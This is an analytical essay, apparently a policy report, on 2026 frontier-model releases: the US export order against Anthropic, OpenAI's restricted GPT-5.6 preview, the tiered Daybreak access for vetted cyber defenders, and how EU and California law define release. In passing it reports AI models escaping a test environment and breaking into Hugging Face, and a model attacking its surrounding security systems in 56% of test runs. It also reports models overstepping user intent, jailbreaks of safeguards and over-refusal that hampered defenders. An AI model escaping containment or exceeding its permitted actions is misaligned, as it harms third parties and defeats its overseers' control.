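The best argument for the export order is that Anthropic itself had said Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so evidence of a weakness in those safeguards was a reason to act quickly. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves" by describing its product as a weapon. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June offered only voluntary cooperation,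 while Commerce's letter worked within hours.

There is also a practical case for such a broad ban. Anthropic already refused to serve China, but distillers had reached Claude through false accounts and resellers. Restricting only a few hostile countries would have left those routes open.

A nationality rule is a poor way to stop cyberattacks. If Anthropic had been able to follow the rule exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. The actual shutdown cut off attackers of every nationality, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen to help.

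The order could also weaken demand for American AI. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the analyst Martin Chorzempa argued that export controls encourage customers to find other suppliers. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI. The US government had a programme to promote AI exports. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to cut off foreign users abruptly showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme.

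Commerce could cut off access only because the models were hosted, since it could not have recalled downloaded weights. Shevlane had suggested that governments could set the rules for hosted models, but the government cut off access before writing any binding rules.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear and fair standards based on technical facts. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had similar concerns. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and asked whether other models had the same abilities.

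Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective government-wide standards, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). But when another member asked what would make the next company cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

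## GPT-5.6, offered in the API and Codex before ChatGPT

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to only about 20 organisations, through the API and Codex but not ChatGPT. In April, it had released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT subscribers a day before API customers. For GPT-5.6, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the release, and OpenAI told the government which organisations were taking part.

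The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that description. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 73.5% and Claude Mythos Preview 74.2%.

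### How an organisation got access

According to OpenAI's help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, only organisations with an account representative at OpenAI were eligible for the preview. This presumably favoured large customers. Eligible organisations had to wait for an invitation, as there was no application form or waiting list and OpenAI's support staff could not add anyone. Even after an invited organisation had enrolled, OpenAI might review it further before switching on access.

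Each approval covered particular API organisations and Codex workspaces. A company approved for only the API or only Codex could not use GPT-5.6 in the other. A paid ChatGPT plan gave no access, so Willison's method of reaching GPT-5.5 through a Codex login would not have worked for GPT-5.6.

The preview did not automatically include members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals, or people who had tested early versions of the model, so some testers lost a model they were already using. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote of starting to "go insane" after losing access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

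*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name the participants or say what kinds of organisation they were. OpenAI's post on the general release included endorsements from exactly 20 companies, among them Cursor, Shopify, Cisco, Microsoft and Figma. That may be a coincidence, since some of them could have tested the model before the preview. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the preview was also available through Amazon Bedrock, although OpenAI's announcement mentions only the API and Codex.

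In April, the API had come last partly because it can carry requests from people OpenAI cannot identify. An invitation list avoids much of this problem, because OpenAI can enable a model for individual API organisations. But a participant's contract determined whether it could build GPT-5.6 into a product for its own customers, so some unidentified end users may still have reached the model during the preview. OpenAI could probably also have offered the model in ChatGPT to a few company workspaces, and neither its announcement nor the help page explains why it did not.

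### What 20 organisations can test

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The preview was much better suited to showing how the safeguards affected legitimate users.

A company that runs GPT-5.6 on its own code will notice if a safety check blocks a code review or delays an agent, and it can tell its OpenAI account representative what the engineer was trying to do. When a check blocks a ChatGPT user's request, OpenAI often has to guess from the conversation whether the block was a mistake.

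Real projects could also expose the agent's own mistakes. In coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In another test, OpenAI placed a user's changes where the model might overwrite them. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. A company with backups and a contact at OpenAI can find out how often such mistakes happen with real files at relatively low risk.

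OpenAI could learn much less about attackers from the preview. If none of the 20 organisations was hostile, their use of the model could not show whether a filter caught attacks. OpenAI had to get that evidence from people it had asked to attack the model. Four private companies began testing the safeguards on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, through a special API connection that behaved like the finished product. The UK AI Security Institute ran separate tests. This work required a few accounts for testers but no customers, although the delay before general release left more time for it.

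OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that the company relied on to predict how Sol would behave in consumer use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new version of the last answer, and used an automated grader to look for violations of its content rules. The simulation predicted two statistically significant changes. Violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. In 100 million answers, the first change would mean about 20,000 more violations, though twenty companies working on software might never see one.

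The simulation is a sensible way to test a model on real consumers' questions before exposing them to it. But it covered only text conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also replaced only one answer in each conversation, so it can't show how a distressed person would react to Sol's answer or what they would ask next. OpenAI also tested longer conversations about mental health and self-harm, but with simulated users. It ran the ChatGPT simulation only for Sol, although people on free plans would get Terra first.

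A preview for businesses is also unlikely to reach teenagers. OpenAI first published a dedicated set of tests for under-18 users after the general release, with its August update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT.

### General release on 9 July

OpenAI announced late on 7 July that the preview would end on Thursday, 9 July, 13 days after it began. From then on, any developer in a supported country could use all three models through the API at the preview prices. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT users received different models depending on their plan and which part of the product they used.

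| ChatGPT plan | Ordinary chat | ChatGPT Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No GPT-5.6 model at first | Terra |
| Plus and Business | Sol | Sol, Terra or Luna |
| Pro and Enterprise | Sol, and the stronger Sol Pro | Sol, Terra or Luna |

ChatGPT Work, an agent launched the same day, gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In ordinary chat, paying users got Sol only at medium reasoning effort or higher.

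Free ChatGPT users who never opened Work or Codex therefore waited longer for GPT-5.6. By the autumn, Luna was becoming their default model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, to about $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

### What changed during the preview

OpenAI published a system card at the start of the preview and another at the general release, so outsiders can compare the two.

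| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| Difficult cyber cases caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Difficult cyber cases caught from the request alone | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Difficult biology cases caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Sol's safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Attacks on the safeguards by outside testers | A brief mention | Separate sections on four companies and the UK institute |

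The small differences in detection rates could come from changes to the checks or the test set. The identical biology scores suggest that OpenAI did not retrain the model in between, although it may not have repeated those tests.

The new material on outside testing is more informative. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything the four companies found before launch. It also worked to fix the jailbreaks the UK institute reported.

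The July card also gives more prominence to false alarms. It describes the option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI had already described this option for Codex in June, so it was probably not a lesson from the preview. OpenAI also tightened the rules of Trusted Access for Cyber. Individual members had to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or lose their special access.

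The published record links these changes more closely to the testers than to the preview's customers. OpenAI wrote that "trusted partners" had helped it strengthen the safeguards, but the July card has no section on what those partners experienced. Altman said in a television interview on release day that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI may have good reason to keep the most important fixes secret, but outsiders can't tell how much the 13 days with customers improved the model's safety.

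### Was the request binding?

The arrangement between OpenAI and the administration seems not to have been legally required. OpenAI called it voluntary, and neither side has pointed to an order, a licence requirement or a penalty. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited Trump's June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

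In a memo to staff on 25 June, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported a milder public description from OpenAI, in which it would share customers' names and the government would give feedback. The two accounts amount to the same thing if OpenAI dropped every customer that officials objected to, but neither OpenAI nor the government has disclosed whether officials objected to any.

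OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks, and Lutnick, who had ordered the restrictions, spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6 on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* said the case showed "just how voluntary that review really is".

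Fear of a similar order is probably not the whole explanation, though. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models, and Altman told staff that a limited preview was the quickest way to a wide release. Most plausibly, OpenAI was free to refuse but expected refusing to hurt it more than a short delay would.

### Should this become the normal way to release a model?

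OpenAI took part in the process but objected to it, writing that government-controlled access should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The treatment of Trusted Access for Cyber supports this objection. OpenAI had already checked the identities of professional cyber defenders, but the preview gave them no right to use OpenAI's strongest model for their work.

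The case for a restricted start is that a company can widen access later but cannot undo an attack. It was useful, for example, to repair the UK institute's jailbreaks before millions of people could look for their own. A delay before launch is also less disruptive than a withdrawal afterwards. Most of Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks after they had started using it, while most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6.

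That argument is much stronger for Sol than for Luna. Luna scored below GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, on three of the four cybersecurity tests in OpenAI's release post. On ExploitBench, for example, Luna scored 33.2%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5. Withholding Luna therefore kept a cheap model from developers while doing little to limit attackers.

Other critics were more worried about the lack of rules than about the delay. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised the export order, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or transparency. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had spoken of a "backdoor licensing regime" before the preview. Roytburg and Nolan report the concern that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. This is a serious problem even if officials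 acted fairly in June, because a company they left out would have had no decision to challenge.

Altman sounded more positive once the preview was over. He told the interviewer that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next release to go more smoothly. Thirteen days was fairly quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether the process was fair because neither OpenAI nor the government has published the list of participants or the reasons for choosing them.

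## GPT-6 Astra and the levels of access for vetted security teams

OpenAI gave no priority in the GPT-5.6 preview to security professionals it had already vetted. It released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users began to get the model a day later. Daybreak members also have a more lasting privilege, because some models refuse fewer of their requests.

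### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started the programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, the programme mainly restored access that automated monitors had taken away. By May it also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that the public could not use. By then OpenAI had also begun calling its security products Daybreak.

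In August OpenAI split trusted access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outer safety checks from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models still refuse what they were trained to refuse. It is meant for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less. Its users include penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

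Defenders had been complaining about refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. The refusals had hampered defenders in July, when OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, said Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He thought Blue would fix this.

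### What a 95% completion rate measures

To show what Red adds, OpenAI collected requests for advanced help with attacks, such as bypassing a login check or combining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies. The models refused this request in the other three set-ups.

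OpenAI designed this test to measure how often a model responds, so Sol's 1.5% does not mean that Sol lacks the skill. Results on tests of skill were mixed.

- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits on a test called ExploitGym. It also did better at finding new flaws and judging their severity.
- Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.
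- Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploit test, when each model had 300 turns. The gap narrowed with 600 turns.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, which OpenAI's own post contradicts.

Removing the outer checks changed Sol's score by only half a point, because Sol itself refused nearly every request. Blue members therefore gain little for the most aggressive kinds of work, and this test doesn't show how much they gain for ordinary defence. The outer checks matter more against someone who has already got past the model's own refusals, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests had shown.

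OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software, where it found more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system and two in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google has fixed a high-severity V8 flaw found in this work. OpenAI did not report running Sol on the same software, so these results are good evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber can find flaws, but not that it is better at this than the general model.

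### Who can join, and what an approval covers

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. The extra security disables passwords and email recovery, so someone who loses all their keys may lose the account. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to meet the account requirements, a month later than it had first announced.

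Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator must submit it. One application covers both the API and ChatGPT with Codex. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may have Red as an exception.

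After approval, a team still has to apply its access to individual requests. For example, a bank with Red approval might want to test its own login system over the API. An owner of the bank's API organisation first enables Daybreak for one project, which cannot be the default project. The engineer then uses that project's key, names a model that Red covers and adds a setting to request Red access. If the engineer leaves out the setting, the newer models apply their standard refusals. Codex has a switch for the same purpose, which is off by default.

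The bank needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a more capable specialist model from November, and must send its requests from approved network addresses. If the bank has zero data retention, it must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated scanning system.

The bank cannot pass its Daybreak access on to customers, because OpenAI forbids members from reselling it or building it into products for outsiders. This rule avoids the problem of unvetted end users. Axios reports an exception for large partners such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which can use the models in security products and in work for their customers.

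At the end of November, the levels worked as follows.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
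| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue has therefore become less useful with each new generation. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Blue members would get access to Astra for advanced security work after an initial group of testers. Almost three months later, only Blue members whose employers also had Red could use it for that work.

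Cloud customers may be further behind. For Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI lists only GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red.

### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI announced in early August that it was slowing Astra's development. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. It held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August.

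On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the material might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

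OpenAI was worried about the model's own behavior as well as its users'. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and the tempting option of attacking the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, a failure it had just spent weeks training against.

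OpenAI then released Astra in stages. A limited set of Daybreak organisations got access first, on 3 September, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Business and Pro subscribers followed on 4 September, and Plus subscribers a few hours later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Amazon began selling the model on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). For companies on Enterprise plans, an administrator had to switch it on first.

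The API date is less clear. OpenAI's changelog lists Astra's API release under 3 September, but that day OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) described the model as "not yet generally available". A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that the model was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, so most developers probably got it a few days after the changelog date.

Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI compensated paying users for each day they waited. A spokesperson cited computing capacity as well as safety, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*.

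A head start of a day or so could not have given defenders time to fix much, whereas Project Glasswing's members had Claude Mythos Preview for months. The difference in refusals mattered more, because the public version of Astra would not write even a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a flaw), according to The Next Web (2026).

### GPT-6.2 and its stricter defaults

Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it after internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards.

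OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, to selected Red customers only. It rated this model Critical too. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks.

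On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API at the same time. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity but did not give vetted organisations a preview first. Sol, the everyday model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's test on recent V8 and Chrome flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

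OpenAI relied on stricter default limits in every channel instead of a staged release. It acknowledged that these limits hinder some legitimate research into software flaws. It also acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, so a defender without Red approval may do better with GPT-6 Astra. At launch, only a smaller group within Red got GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

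PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI restricted its best cyber model because of the risk, then began openly selling models with similar abilities two weeks later. It concludes that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools as defenders.

That goes too far, because an attacker with an ordinary account first has to get past the refusals and filters. The worry is still reasonable, since both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI tightened the models' refusals in response, but the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought this solved only part of the problem.

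Google took a simpler approach with Gemini 4 Carbon in October. On 28 October, when only selected users could try it, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it first among all models. Carbon's release resembled the GPT-5.6 preview more than Daybreak, because people either had access to the model or did not. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI gave all its paying customers the model but varied what it would do for them. Companies may release a model selectively because of safety, limited capacity or ordinary testing, and Google's reason cannot be inferred from Carbon's high score.

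### Chat, Work and Codex in one app

OpenAI's products have also become harder to separate. In July, Codex became the new ChatGPT desktop app, which combines Chat, Work and Codex. The previous app became ChatGPT Classic, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

In September, a Plus subscriber could use Astra in Work and Codex but not in Chat, where the best model available was GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting Astra in Chat required a more expensive plan, and even the $100 Pro plan allowed only 50 messages a week. Cost and capacity are more likely reasons for these limits than safety, since the same subscriber could use a switch to move from Chat to Work and ask Astra the same question there, where the model also has more tools.

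The API has also become less separate from OpenAI's other products. On 10 September OpenAI opened a test version of its Agents API, which lets developers build products on the software that runs Codex. From 28 October, eligible Pro and Business subscribers could claim up to $500 a month in free API credits. A company can also set up ChatGPT Work and Codex to use Astra through Amazon Bedrock, so its staff work in OpenAI's app while their requests go to Amazon.

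It is therefore harder to tell what users can do with a model from whether a product is for consumers or developers. A Plus subscriber can give an agent a long task and let it run commands, which once suggested that the user was a developer with an API key. For advanced security work in November, Daybreak approval mattered more than the choice between Codex and the API, because both applied fewer refusals to approved users and standard refusals to everyone else.

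Whom OpenAI can vet still depends on the channel, because it may not know who uses an API customer's product. Keeping Daybreak out of most customer-facing products works because few people need its security features. OpenAI cannot keep GPT-6.2 as a whole out of those products, because much of the API's purpose is to serve other companies' customers.

### Researchers who work alone

The system is hardest on people without an employer in the programme. An independent researcher can join Blue, but the newest models that refuse less at that level are GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released on 22 September. On Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models, the researcher faces the same restrictions as any other customer. An employee of a company with Red approval can use all of these models with fewer refusals, even if less experienced than the researcher.

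OpenAI has good reasons to prefer organisations. A company has administrators who can remove a user, and it can restrict requests to its own network. It is also more likely to have an isolated system for dangerous tests, which protects others if the model acts outside its permitted limits. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber without its usual safety instructions, the model did so in 5.51% of graded runs. The figure for GPT-6 Cyber was 0.07%, so the need for isolation is a weaker reason for the newest model, although an approved person could still misuse it.

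The restriction also has a drawback for OpenAI, because a researcher who cannot get help from Astra may turn to a model with downloadable weights, which is probably weaker but which nobody monitors. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access, but according to International Business Times it is for government agencies and providers of essential services, not individuals.

Requiring approval in advance also works badly in an emergency. A small company may see no need for Daybreak until someone breaks into its systems, and then it has to apply, set up the required security and wait. OpenAI does not promise a decision by a particular date. Blue would have helped Hugging Face's responders only if they had joined before the attack.

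OpenAI could reduce the burden on independent researchers without opening Red to everyone. Software companies often credit the people who report flaws, so a researcher's record is fairly easy to check. OpenAI already allows exceptions for some individuals, and it could publish a standard for these exceptions, such as a minimum number of confirmed and responsibly reported flaws.

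## How laws treat release through an API, a chat product or a preview

Laws on frontier AI mostly let developers choose who gets a model first and through which channel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have largely made that choice themselves. A developer's duties usually begin with a particular event, such as first making a model available to someone outside the company. The law's wording determines whether releasing a preview or a coding agent counts as such an event.

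### "Placing on the market" and "deploying"

Under the European Union's AI Act, the relevant event is "placing on the market", which means making a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act's preamble lists APIs, downloads, software libraries and physical copies as possible routes.

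In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. They include offering it through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. The last example covers a company that gives no one else access to its model but uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. The examples are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and each case needs its own assessment.

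Under the EU AI Act, a developer that places a model on the market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. A developer cannot avoid this classification by citing its safeguards, so it presumably could not avoid it by restricting the model to vetted customers either. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

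California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" as letting anyone outside the company use, change or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

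New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of "deploy". The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, so this duty can begin before release.

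A model's first release triggers the main legal duties, whichever channel the developer uses. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in its coding agent on 5 February 2026 and in the API 19 days later. SB 53 required the transparency report by 5 February. OpenAI considered the API risky enough to need more work, but opening it probably created no new reporting duty unless OpenAI had substantially modified the model in the meantime.

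### Four kinds of release

The table shows how the two definitions apply to four ways of using or offering a new frontier model. New York's results will match California's, except for the disclosure statement.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Not on the market, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU | Not deployed, but some duties cover internal use |
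| Preview for 20 organisations | On the market if the developer supplies the model in the EU, even free | Deployed, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Coding agent for subscribers | On the market | Deployed |
| Public chat product | On the market | Deployed |

Under EU law, it is hard to tell whether a model used internally counts as being on the market. A model that researchers use only for experiments probably doesn't count, but one that screens ChatGPT users' messages for misuse probably does, because OpenAI relies on such checks to offer the service. The status of an unreleased model that writes some of ChatGPT's code is less clear, and the Commission's examples do not establish how essential a model's work must be to the service for the model to count.

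Previews are the difficult case under California law. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations partly to learn whether its safeguards worked, but the preview was probably a deployment because the organisations could also use the model for their own work. The earlier testing by companies that OpenAI asked to attack the safeguards fits the exception for evaluation much better. The distinction made little practical difference, because OpenAI published a system card on the first day of the preview. Project Glasswing was more clearly a deployment, since its members used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in real software.

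Neither law sets a minimum number of customers. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because one customer can do a lot of harm. But it means that a developer that meets the publication duty when 20 companies have the model may not have to publish again when millions of people get it. If GPT-5.6 was unchanged, SB 53 probably did not require the second system card that OpenAI published for its general release.

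Whether the preview put GPT-5.6 on the EU market also depends on where the customers are. OpenAI has not named the participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether it supplied the model to anyone in the EU during the preview. Even if all the participants were American, the Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market if one of them had built it into a product and sold that product there.

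SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, which might include a model tuned for a coding agent. Each large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer that counts few changes as substantial could therefore release more variants under one report.

### Rules for chat products

Some laws apply to the product people talk to, whatever model it uses. California passed SB 243 on companion chatbots in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which had more substantial limits, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be used in both a companion app covered by SB 243 and a debugging tool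 exempt from it.

Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Lawmakers named the law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that operators must assess risks before launch. A developer that releases a model to API customers first and to the public later would therefore have different duties at each step.

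The EU also has rules for products. Under the AI Act, a company that offers an AI system for talking to people must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A service like web search in ChatGPT can reach that size. An API has no comparable audience of its own, because the people who use it indirectly are users of many separate products.

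General consumer law can also apply to the launch of a chat product. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A company that sells only through an API makes fewer promises to the public, so it is less exposed to such claims.

### A chatbot built on another company's API

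If a start-up builds a companion app on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider of the model under the Commission's guidelines, and the start-up may be the provider of the system. Each provider has its own duties. OpenAI still has the model provider's duties if it first supplies the model outside the EU and the start-up then sells the app in the EU. But if OpenAI has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, those duties pass to the start-up.

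The start-up can also become a model provider by changing the model enough. The European Commission suggests a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original. If OpenAI's model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the start-up would have to use more than 10²⁶ to modify it, far more than a small company could normally afford.

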